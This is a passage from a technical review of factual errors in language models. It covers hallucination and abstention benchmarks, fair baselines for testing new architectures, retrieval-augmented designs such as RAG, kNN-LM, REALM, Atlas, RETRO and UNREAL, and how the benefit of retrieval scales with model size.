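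Leading models also score lower on knowledge than on reasoning in HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions divided equally between the two. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. The halves may differ in difficulty, so each model's drop proves little. The eight-point gap between the models on knowledge is more informative, because they scored the same on reasoning.

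The SimpleQA Verified scores that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025 predate all of these models. The best was an F1 score of 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right, so it gives some credit for declining to answer.

### What the spread suggests about abstention

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable answers about 90% of the questions and Argon about 50%. The models could differ in how many facts they store, the confidence threshold for answering, or both.

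Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 12 more answers than Argon, adding 10 right answers and 2 or 3 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 gives about 20 more than Carbon, adding 7 right and 13 wrong. The added answers are less accurate in the second comparison, as one would expect if models that answer more questions do so by including answers they are less certain of. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models may have answered different questions.

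Google's models show a similar pattern over time. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still had the highest net score of the 40 models covered by The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, at 13 points. Its net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15% on the same version of the test, or about 8% wrong. The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers and about a fifth as many wrong ones. Training a model to decline more often would have this effect, whereas a design that stored many more facts should have raised accuracy.

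OpenAI's newer models improved on both hallucination rate and accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Wrong answers fell from about 38 per 100 questions to 19. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, lowered the rate from 60% to 54% and gained 8 points of accuracy. The short gap suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI further trained an existing network. A week is too short to train a large model from scratch, but OpenAI may have been developing both models for months.

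Scoring may have encouraged these changes. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued, like Kalai and colleagues, against grading that rewards guessing. All but three models tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company now counts the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking, so developers who want a high rank have a reason to train their models not to guess.

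None of this shows how much architecture matters. Google did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's parameter count, the details of its architecture or its training methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether a successor makes fewer errors because of abstention training, cleaner data, a larger network or different attention layers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train one architecture with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then repeat both runs with a different architecture.

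Because of this spread, any test of a new design should have both systems answer the same share of the questions. Researchers can rank each system's answers by confidence, keep the most confident 60%, for example, and count the errors among those. If the new design makes fewer errors only because it answers fewer questions, its advantage will shrink or vanish in this comparison.

### How size and web search change the errors

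Allen-Zhu and Li found that storage capacity grows with the number of parameters, so larger transformers should recall more facts. This is hard to check on the leading models. Artificial Analysis plots its scores against parameter count only for models with downloadable weights, because the developers of most other models keep the number secret.

A model's price gives a rough hint about its size. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did. On the older version of the test, Sol had a net score of 42 and a hallucination rate of 54%, compared with 43 and 51% for Astra. If Sol is much smaller, its size has made very little difference to these results. But prices also reflect profit margins and efficiency, so Sol may not be much smaller.

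A small model can have a low hallucination rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. This means that on 99% of the questions it failed to get right, it declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer. A model can also be accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. The Decoder attributed Gemini 3 Pro's leading score mainly to its accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 88%. Accuracy may depend more on size and the hallucination rate more on training, but these comparisons don't hold training constant.

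Web search ought to help most with the questions a model would otherwise miss. Measuring the effect takes one model and one set of questions, with the search tool switched on and then off. Suppose the model answers a share A correctly from memory, search rescues a share s of the questions it would have missed, and misleading search results spoil a share m of those it would have got right. Then

accuracy with search = A(1 − m) + (1 − A)s

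Suppose a model answers a share A of questions correctly without search, and a search tool rescues a share s of its misses but spoils a share m of its right answers. Search raises accuracy only if (1 − A)s is larger than Am. For Opus 5.5, where A is 65%, a tool that rescued 80% of the misses and spoiled 2% of the right answers would raise accuracy to about 92%. At 65% accuracy, search helps only if s is more than about twice m. At 90%, s has to be more than nine times m, so a more accurate model needs a tool with a lower m relative to s to gain anything.

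AA-Omniscience gives A for the current models but not s or m, so we cannot tell from its closed-book scores how far search lowers their errors. A model with search might also attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, and get some of them wrong. Researchers therefore need to count both right and wrong answers, with and without search.

### Four comparisons a new design should face

If a model with 1 billion parameters that looks up facts in a database answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, whether that is impressive depends on the model it is compared with.

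Researchers should first compare a new system with a matched baseline, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. If the baseline scores 20% and the new system scores 60%, the new system recalls more at this scale, and neither extra data nor extra size explains the difference. Both models also need the same training on when to answer and when to decline. Size is harder to match when a design adds a memory layer, because the layer's table adds many parameters but little computation. Researchers should compare such a design with two baselines, one with equal total parameters and one with equal computation per token.

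Next, the laboratory should give the baseline the same facts through ordinary retrieval, by placing fetched text before the question. If the baseline now scores 58%, access to the database accounts for 38 of the 40 points, and the new design for 2. If the new design still won clearly, that would show that building the lookup into the model works better than adding it afterwards. Recurrent and diffusion models have no database of their own, so the laboratory should give them and the baseline the same retrieval tool and check whether the advantage remains.

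A larger transformer with equal training compute tests whether the laboratory could have spent its money better. The usual estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the new design takes 1.5 times as much compute to train as a matched one-billion-parameter transformer, the same compute could train a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer on the same data. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the extra half-billion parameters could hold up to a billion bits, or about 60 million of the birth dates in their experiments. Outperforming this larger transformer would show that the new design uses compute better than scaling does, at least at that budget. The compute budget should also include extracting facts and building the database.

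The last comparison is with a current leading model with search, which is what a user could choose today. A new system that won would be useful in practice, especially if it were also cheaper or faster. The win would not show whether its design was the cause, since the two systems would also differ in data, size and training. A small prototype will almost always lose on broad questions, but this is weak evidence about its architecture because the leading model has had far more training. The prototype has a better chance in a narrow field where its database is more complete or more current than the web.

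A design that beats the first three baselines but loses to the fourth is a good candidate for training at a larger scale. One that beats only the matched baseline may just be a less efficient way to get the gains that a search tool provides.

### Common distortions

The most obvious unfair comparison is between a system that can look up answers (open-book) and a transformer working from memory (closed-book). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, in which a Wikipedia document must explicitly support every answer. That rule is sensible for testing memory, because models have probably read Wikipedia in training, but it also makes every answer available to a system allowed to search Wikipedia. That system's score would measure how well it searches and reads, so it would not be comparable with a closed-book score.

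A fact store can also cover a test unusually well. T-REx takes its facts from Wikidata, so a system that queries Wikidata holds all the answers. If the store covers a share c of the questions, and the system has accuracy a on those and b on the rest, then

accuracy = ca + (1 − c)b

A system that correctly answers 90% of the questions its store covers and 10% of the rest scores 90% overall when the store covers every question, but 34% when it covers only 30% of them. Researchers should report the share of questions covered and give the two accuracies separately. FActScore creates a related problem because it grades biographies against Wikipedia, so a system that copies from Wikipedia is marked correct even where Wikipedia is wrong.

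A test can favour a new model if its questions were selected for being hard for earlier ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* kept only questions that remained challenging for models, and Haas and colleagues filtered theirs in a similar way. Suppose two models each know the answers to half of a large set of questions, with each half chosen independently at random. If the test's makers keep only the questions that the first model missed, it will score zero and the second will score 50%, although both know the same amount. Real filtering is milder and uses several models, but a new design may still have an advantage over those used in the filtering.

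Published tests can leak into training data, and a search tool can find their answer keys online. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, so there was no sign that memorized answers were widely inflating scores. This does not rule out models finding the answers through search, so a system with web access should be tested on questions whose answer keys are not online.

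Faulty questions distort the scores of cautious models most. When Artificial Analysis revised its test, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. The revision changed several things, and Google may have altered Argon between the two tests. Still, if a model gives only a few wrong answers per 100 questions, a few mistakes in the answer key can double its apparent error rate. Showing that a new design has halved a 4% rate would therefore require a test with unusually few errors.

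The hardest distortion to avoid comes from measuring gains only on small models, since few researchers can afford to train large ones. A design might raise a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10% to 20% on facts that a transformer a hundred times larger would remember anyway, and testing at a single size cannot reveal this. Researchers can train the design and its baseline at three or four sizes and check whether the gap holds, preferably with separate scores for famous and obscure facts, because a larger transformer is likely to catch up on the famous ones first.

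## How can retrieval be built into a language model?

Retrieval usually puts fetched text in the prompt and leaves the transformer unchanged. Other designs change how the network finds or reads the text, and they are worth the extra work only if they outperform the usual method.

### Passages in the prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name, RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their system answers a question x as follows:

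1. One network has already turned every passage z into a vector. A second network turns the question into a vector.
2. The software finds the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. A softmax over these scores gives each passage a probability p(z|x).
3. A transformer with 400 million parameters reads the question together with one passage and gives each possible answer y a probability p(y|x,z).
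4. The system combines the passages:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*. A passage about Mary Shelley has a probability of 0.7 and makes the right answer 90% likely, while a passage about horror films has a probability of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely. The overall probability of the right answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Current systems usually put several passages into one prompt instead and combine them through attention.

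The main test was Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers. RAG matched a reference answer exactly on 44.5% of them, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a transformer about 27 times the size of RAG's generator. T5 answered without consulting any documents, so much of the gap may come from RAG's access to Wikipedia. Lewis and colleagues also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written by RAG and the other by a similar generator without retrieval. Raters judged RAG's clue more factual in 43% of pairs and the other model's in 7%.

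### Looking up the next word

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, fetches single tokens instead of passages. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer over a large text and stored an entry for every token. Each entry pairs the vector that the transformer computed for the preceding text with the token that came next. When the model writes, the software finds the stored vectors closest to the current one. Each neighbour gets a weight of exp(−distance), and after scaling the weights to add up to one, the software sums them for each next token. This gives p_kNN, which it mixes with the transformer's own prediction:

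p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

Suppose that after "The novel Frankenstein was written by" the transformer gives "Percy" a probability of 0.30 and "Mary" only 0.20. The search returns three neighbours. "Mary" followed two of them, at distances 1 and 2, and "Percy" followed the third, at distance 2. The weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so p_kNN is 0.79 for "Mary" and 0.21 for "Percy". With λ = 0.25, the best value in the main experiment, the mixture is

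- Mary: 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35
- Percy: 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.28

and the model now writes the right name.

On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the datastore lowered the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. Khandelwal and colleagues then trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a datastore of 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for the same network trained on all 3 billion tokens, so looking text up worked better than training on it, at least for a network this small.

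*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) tested whether a transformer that had memorised its training text could replace the datastore. Mixing in the predictions of a deliberately overtrained transformer helped very little. But these results all measure perplexity. Khandelwal and colleagues found facts and names among the cases where the datastore helped most, but also near-copies of training sentences, which would lower perplexity without making the model any more truthful.

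### Training the search and the reader together

Lewis and colleagues started from a search network that had already learned from questions with known relevant passages. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained one on plain text. They hid a name or date in a sentence, fetched passages, and adjusted both the search network and the reader to make the hidden words more probable. The probability of the right words is the same sum over passages that RAG uses. Training pushes each passage's search score up or down in proportion to

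r(z) = [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) − 1] × p(z|x)

A passage therefore rises in the ranking, without anyone having to label it, if it makes the right words more likely than the passages do on average. If the average is 0.2, a passage with a search probability of 0.1 that raises the chance to 0.8 gets a push of (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.3. A passage with the same search probability that lowers the chance to 0.05 gets a push of −0.075.

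This training can fail at the start because the untrained search returns unrelated passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the search then receives no useful signal. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the search network on an easier task, matching a sentence to the document it came from. The stored passage vectors also go out of date as the network changes, so a second process recomputed them about every 500 training steps. When the vectors were recomputed 30 times less often, accuracy on the development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

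REALM, which had 330 million parameters, scored 40.4% on Natural Questions, while T5-11B scored 34.5% without retrieving documents. ORQA is a fairer comparison because it was an earlier retrieval system with the same size and fine-tuning. It scored 33.3%, so REALM's new training method added about 7 points.

*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) scaled joint training of the search network and the reader to 11 billion parameters. The reader encodes each passage separately, and its decoder attends to all of them while writing. One of the training methods tested computes the probability of the right answer given each passage alone, then trains the search network to rank the passages by that probability. After fine-tuning on 64 examples, Atlas scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, against 39.6% for PaLM, a Google transformer with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval.

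Atlas had less of an advantage over a large transformer that was also given search results. Earlier researchers had given Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, 50 passages per question from Google. With 15 examples each, Gopher scored 38.4% and Atlas 38.7%. Gopher needed 450 runs of the network per question to reach that score, and a procedure with only 50 runs scored 32.7%. Joint training thus gave a much smaller model about the same accuracy with far less computation, but did not make it more reliable than Gopher.

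### RETRO

All these systems search once per question or once per token. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built a model called RETRO that searches repeatedly as it writes and has extra layers for reading the results:

1. The software cuts the text into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an older transformer whose weights stay fixed, turns each chunk into a vector.
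2. The software finds the database chunks with the nearest vectors and fetches each one with the 64 tokens that followed it in its document.
3. A small encoder turns this fetched text into vectors.
4. In every third layer, starting from the sixth, the main network attends to the fetched text. This is cross-attention: the queries come from the model's own text, and the keys and values come from the neighbours.

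The model uses the neighbours of one chunk to predict the next chunk. It does not use them to predict the same chunk, because the search would reveal tokens that the model has not yet written. For example, when a chunk ends with "The novel Frankenstein was written by", a neighbour with similar wording may continue with "Mary Shelley", and the model can use that name through cross-attention when it predicts the next chunk.

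Searching by chunk also saves space. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes to store its vectors for Wikipedia, while RETRO's index takes 215 gigabytes. This let them search 1.75 trillion tokens.

RETRO's best-known result is that, with 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on a majority of the test sets in the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. It improved on a matched baseline by about as much as making the baseline ten times larger would. Some of this gain came from copying. On one set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 22.96 to 3.92 with the full database, which contained parts of the test text. With only Wikipedia to search, it fell to 18.97, close to the 19.54 of kNN-LM. But RETRO still beat its baseline on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the nearest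 training text, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

RETRO's question-answering results were weaker. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions with 20 passages per question, it scored 45.5%, well above its closed-book baseline (30.4%) but below Fusion-in-Decoder (51.4%), the earlier reader design that Atlas also uses. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that RETRO relied too little on the retrieved text.

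### RETRO against passages in the prompt

Unlike those two comparisons, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) gave RETRO's own baseline the same passages as RETRO. The researchers rebuilt RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters and trained matching GPT models on the same 330 billion tokens. They also tried a variant, RETRO++, that puts the most relevant passage in the prompt and reads the others by cross-attention. The table gives exact-match scores after fine-tuning.

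| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | 36.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT, passages in the prompt | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| RETRO, passages by cross-attention | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| RETRO++, best passage in the prompt | 54.1% | 66.7% |

On Natural Questions, RETRO++ beat closed-book GPT by 18 points. Adding passages to the prompt accounted for 14.8 points, and the RETRO design for the other 3.2. Moving a single passage from cross-attention into the prompt raised the score by 13.2 points. Without fine-tuning on the questions, RETRO++ led GPT by about 1.5 points. Pretraining RETRO took about 25% more GPU time than pretraining GPT.

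Truthfulness in open-ended writing also improved only modestly. At 1.5 billion parameters, the error rate for named entities fell from 39.9% to 37.4% when the models always chose the likeliest token, and barely fell when they sampled at random.

*GPT vs RETRO* (Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev, 2024) compared larger models. Each model received the same five passages, GPT in the prompt and RETRO through cross-attention. The scores are averages over six tasks, mostly questions about documents. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

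| GPT size (RETRO size) | GPT, untuned | RETRO, untuned | GPT, LoRA | RETRO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 823M (877M) | 6.5 | 8.6 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| 2.25B (2.47B) | 12.2 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| 8.5B (9.5B) | 17.6 | 17.0 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| 22B (24B) | 17.7 | 20.2 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 43B (48B) | 17.7 | 21.8 | 43.7 | 37.4 |

RETRO scored higher than GPT at four of the five model sizes before tuning, but GPT scored higher at every size afterwards, by 5 to 7 points. The untuned scores partly reflect formatting, since a model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring penalises. RETRO seems to have learned to use retrieved text during pretraining, and GPT learned to do so quickly once it was trained for it.

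The 43- and 48-billion-parameter models came from *InstructRetro*, in which Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) added RETRO's layers to a GPT model and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity was clearly better than that of a GPT model trained on the same extra tokens, and the gap did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters, though studies of scaling laws for retrieval test this more fully. After general instruction training, the RETRO model scored on average 7% higher than GPT with retrieval on eight short-answer and reading tasks. The results were about as good when the researchers removed the encoder that reads the neighbours, leaving an ordinary GPT-style network that takes its passages from the prompt. If that holds generally, RETRO's lasting benefit is as a way to train an ordinary transformer.

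These results largely explain why most deployed systems put text in the prompt. This method works with any model that has room for the passages, so a company can change its search engine or its language model without retraining the other. RETRO needs new layers, a long training run with a large database (93 terabytes for the full index), and padding to make short questions fill a chunk. Its original developers had not released their code or weights when Wang and colleagues rebuilt it. *Recurrent Memory-Augmented Transformers with Chunked Attention for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2025) also describes the databases and training infrastructure as obstacles for smaller groups. RETRO also did worse after tuning unless the prompt included passages.

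### Built-in search in 2026

In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) revived the idea, this time with the search inside the model. They used T5Gemma2, which has an encoder for reading and a decoder for writing. The encoder processes every passage once, in advance. When a question arrives, the decoder's own cross-attention queries score the stored passages, and the decoder then reads the stored vectors of the best ones without processing their text again. The search needed only about 164,000 new trained parameters.

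This system averaged 42.2% on four sets of questions, compared with 39.2% for the best separate search pipeline using the same generator. The gains came from questions that need several passages. To find the year the husband of *Frankenstein*'s author died, for example, a system needs one passage linking the book to Mary Shelley and another about Percy Shelley. The second passage may share hardly any words with the question. On Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, the built-in search was slightly worse (53.7% against 55.1%). The stored vectors take about 2.5 terabytes per billion tokens, and the method requires an encoder-decoder model, while most current language models have only a decoder.

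Five months later, several of the same researchers removed that restriction in *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026), which uses an ordinary decoder-only model, with its weights fixed, to produce vectors for both the question and the passages. They trained fewer than 500,000 added parameters. The software then puts the text of the chosen passages in the prompt, so the search is built into the model, but the model reads the passages as in ordinary RAG. The table shows exact-match scores for one model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, with passages from different sources. All three question sets contain questions that need several passages.

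| Passages in the prompt | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 29.9% | 6.8% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 39.1% | 29.1% | 6.4% |
| Separate search model plus a reranker | 43.3% | 31.4% | 13.2% |
| UNREAL | 52.6% | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| Only the correct passages | 64.3% | 57.5% | 47.5% |

This is the clearest case so far of built-in retrieval beating ordinary retrieval, because every row uses the same language model. However, both NVIDIA systems were trained on questions with labelled evidence, and the experiments compared them with pipelines that search only once. A model with a search tool can read about Mary Shelley and then search for her husband, which ought to help with these questions. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that their method could be one step in such a system.

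### How retrieval fails

The search often misses passages needed to answer the question. The best version of UNREAL got all the necessary passages into its top ten for 73% of HotpotQA questions but only 14% of MuSiQue questions. When the evidence is missing, the model relies on knowledge stored in its parameters. In Lewis and colleagues' original system, answers were still correct 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A user may not realise that such an answer came from the model's parameters rather than from the search.

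Irrelevant passages can lower a model's accuracy. Nemotron scored slightly lower on two of the three sets with keyword search than with no passages. The differences are under one point, so the safest reading is that the search made no difference. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2023 when they placed the top search result before each question for GPT models that hadn't been trained to use retrieved text. Accuracy dropped to about 24.5%, which they attributed to the models relying too heavily on noisy passages.

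Fetching more text lowers the chance that the evidence is missing but adds distractions. When Kinderman and colleagues increased the number of passages, accuracy rose and then fell. They also tested another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on NoLiMa, where a relevant sentence is hidden in a long text and the question about it uses different words. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when given all 128,000 tokens, and 25% when given only the passages that UNREAL selected from the same text.

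A retrieved passage can also be relevant but wrong. Izacard and colleagues tested Atlas on questions whose answers had changed, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). When they trained it on the 2020 answers but gave it the 2017 Wikipedia, it gave the 2017 answer to 50.1% of the questions and the 2020 answer to 4.2%. The outdated answers were faithful to the source but false for 2020. The same behaviour makes a retrieval system easy to update. When they trained Atlas on the 2017 answers and swapped in the 2020 Wikipedia, it gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time, without retraining.

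Even then, Atlas gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions. It may have ignored the newer text, or it may have picked up an old club from a player's career history. All these models memorised facts in training, so a memorised answer can conflict with the one in the retrieved text. Limited memory language models are designed to avoid this conflict by not memorising the facts. Lewis and colleagues saw their model use both memory and retrieval within a single sentence. It relied on a particular passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, then finished it with little help from any passage.

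Models also misread passages. Ficek and colleagues describe a small tuned RETRO model that answered "1947" because it was the first date in its text, although another version of the model found the right answer in the same material. In the last row of the Nemotron table, the prompt contained only the correct passages, yet the model still failed to match the reference answer on 36% of HotpotQA questions and 52.5% of MuSiQue questions. Some of those answers were right but worded differently, and exact-match scores don't show whether the model ignored a passage or misunderstood it. UNREAL's failure rate on MuSiQue was 83%, so a perfect search would remove about 31 points and leave most of the failures.

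## Does the benefit of retrieval last as models grow?

A larger transformer stores more facts, so it should gain less from retrieval. In experiments with models of 70 to 80 billion parameters, retrieval still raised average accuracy, but by fewer percentage points than in smaller models. The most systematic study of the question tested models only up to 3 billion parameters, and its conclusion depends on whether the benefit is measured by perplexity or by correct answers.

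### Training tokens or datastore tokens

A developer can train a model on a piece of text or keep the text in a datastore for retrieval. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two uses. The researchers trained transformers of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, using the open OLMo-2 design. They then built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same web collection. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones, so the datastores differed in little except size. For every question, the software put the five best passages in the prompt. The nine benchmarks covered science, common sense and open factual questions.

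The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer. Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − C·N^(−δ)·(D/10N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

L is the perplexity. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. The other letters are constants that differ between benchmarks.

- A·N^(−α) shrinks as the model gets larger.
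- B·D^(−β) shrinks as the model trains on more text.
- L₀ is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text but no retrieval.
- The last term is the gain from retrieval. If δ is positive, larger models gain less. If ζ is positive, models with more training tokens per parameter gain less. The logarithm makes each doubling of a large datastore add about the same amount.

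Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. The formula's predictions differed from held-out results by 6.3% on average, compared with 7.0% for a simpler version that gave every model the same gain and 9.2% for one with no retrieval term. Model size and training therefore affect the gain, but allowing for them improves the predictions only modestly.

A small datastore provided most of the gain. With one datastore token per parameter, the models reached a median of 91% of their largest observed gain. The experiments could not show how small a datastore can be before the gain disappears, because η reached its upper limit of one million on every benchmark. At that value, expanding a datastore from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens raises the predicted gain by only 22%.

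Retrieval also helped when the model had already trained on the text. For models with at least 728 million parameters, a datastore built from their own training text gave 72–92% of the gain that unseen text gave. This makes sense if training leaves much of a text unlearned, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with repeated facts suggest. However, the unseen documents came from the same web collection and probably repeated many familiar facts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate new facts from old ones.

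Singh and colleagues compared using text for training with using it for retrieval by calculating how many training tokens each datastore token saves. Suppose a model trained on 10 billion tokens, with a 2-billion-token datastore, does as well as the formula predicts for a model trained on 16 billion tokens without retrieval. The datastore has saved 6 billion training tokens, or three per datastore token. Retrieval began to replace training efficiently at about five training tokens per parameter (95% interval 2.9 to 6.4). That is a short training run, since even the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 25 tokens per parameter. On Natural Questions, each datastore token saved 0.23 training tokens at about one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred.

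These figures rise because extra training improves well-trained models so little that matching even a small gain from retrieval takes a lot more training. The rise does not mean that these models gain more from retrieval.

### Why small models gain in perplexity and large ones in accuracy

Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they fitted the same formula to the error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On all six, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

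The two results are compatible because perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than any other answer's. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the system retrieves a passage about the Shelleys. In a small model, the passage raises the probability of "Mary Shelley" from 0.1% to 2% and that of "Percy Shelley" from 1% to 5%. The perplexity of the correct answer falls from 1,000 to 50, but the model still answers "Percy Shelley". In a large model, the passage raises the probability of "Mary Shelley" from 30% to 40% and lowers that of "Percy Shelley" from 35% to 30%. Perplexity falls only from 3.3 to 2.5, but the model now answers correctly.

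Singh and colleagues checked this with a third measure, Brier loss. They scaled the probabilities of the answer choices to add up to one, then summed the squared differences from a perfect forecast, which gives the right choice a probability of 1 and the others 0. On five of the six benchmarks, the results followed the same pattern as accuracy. The reversal therefore appears once a measure takes wrong answers into account, even if the model doesn't have to pick an answer.

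Accuracy is a better guide to factual errors than perplexity, because a user sees only the answer the model ranks highest. Retrieved passages can lower perplexity by making the correct answer more likely without correcting any errors. However, these six benchmarks provide little evidence about whether models invent names and dates. They mostly test science and common sense, always include the right answer among the choices, and do not let the model decline to answer.

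### The SimpleQA result

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short, obscure questions, is the benchmark in this study most relevant to factual errors. On it, δ was 0.81 and ζ was 0.39, so retrieval reduced perplexity much more in small, lightly trained models. With the same datastore and the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger gets less than one-sixth of the gain. At 25 training tokens and one datastore token per parameter, the formula predicts that retrieval lowers perplexity by about 0.42 for the 136-million-parameter model and 0.04 for the 3-billion-parameter one.

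The SimpleQA fit was less accurate than most. Its error was 10% on held-out results and 19% on results for a model size left out of the fitting. Much of the 19% error came from the smallest model. When the researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter model instead, the error was 3.4%.

The accuracy results are less encouraging. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA and Natural Questions hardly varied, so Singh and colleagues could not fit an accuracy formula for either. Retrieval did correct some answers, as when a model changed the year of the first Australian prime minister's election from 1977 to 1901. But many retrieved passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Adding the correct answer to the search query, which no real user could do, brought only modest gains.

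In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA with a datastore that included all of Wikipedia, which contains over 70% of the answers. Retrieval raised accuracy from 1.5% to 65.7%, or to 74.0% with a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results. The flat scores in the smaller study therefore don't show that retrieval fails on obscure facts. That study used smaller models without instruction training, and its datastore, a random sample of web pages, probably lacked many of the answers.

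### Larger datastores and larger models

Earlier evidence seemed to favour larger datastores. For *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, 70 times the largest in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Performance on TriviaQA and Natural Questions kept improving as the datastore grew, with no obvious limit. Llama-2 7B with fewer than 100 billion datastore tokens beat Llama-2 13B without retrieval on both tests. Similarly, the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, matched the 12-billion-parameter version when only the smaller one had retrieval. Because neither comparison gave the larger model a datastore, they show that retrieval can substitute for size but don't show whether size still matters when both models have retrieval.

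The claim of no obvious limit also conflicts less with the 91% figure than it seems to. Shao and colleagues plotted datastore size on a logarithmic scale, where a steady rise means that each further gain needs a multiple of the text. Their own results also show how much a small, well-chosen datastore can do:

| Llama-2 7B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64.1% | 26.6% |
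| One version of Wikipedia only | 72.6% | 34.6% |
| All 1.4 trillion tokens | 77.0% | 34.6% |

Wikipedia alone supplied the whole gain on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, and about two-thirds of it on TriviaQA.

Fang and colleagues tested larger models. They trained five transformers with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and used the training datasets as the datastore. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many times more training compute the model would need to do as well without retrieval. The share of errors removed is calculated from the scores.

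| Parameters | MMLU, no retrieval | MMLU, retrieval | Errors removed | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 48.7% | 60.6% | 23% | 5.3× |
| 12.6B | 60.2% | 69.4% | 23% | 7.2× |
| 23.3B | 66.2% | 74.1% | 23% | 4.7× |
| 36.8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 4.2× |
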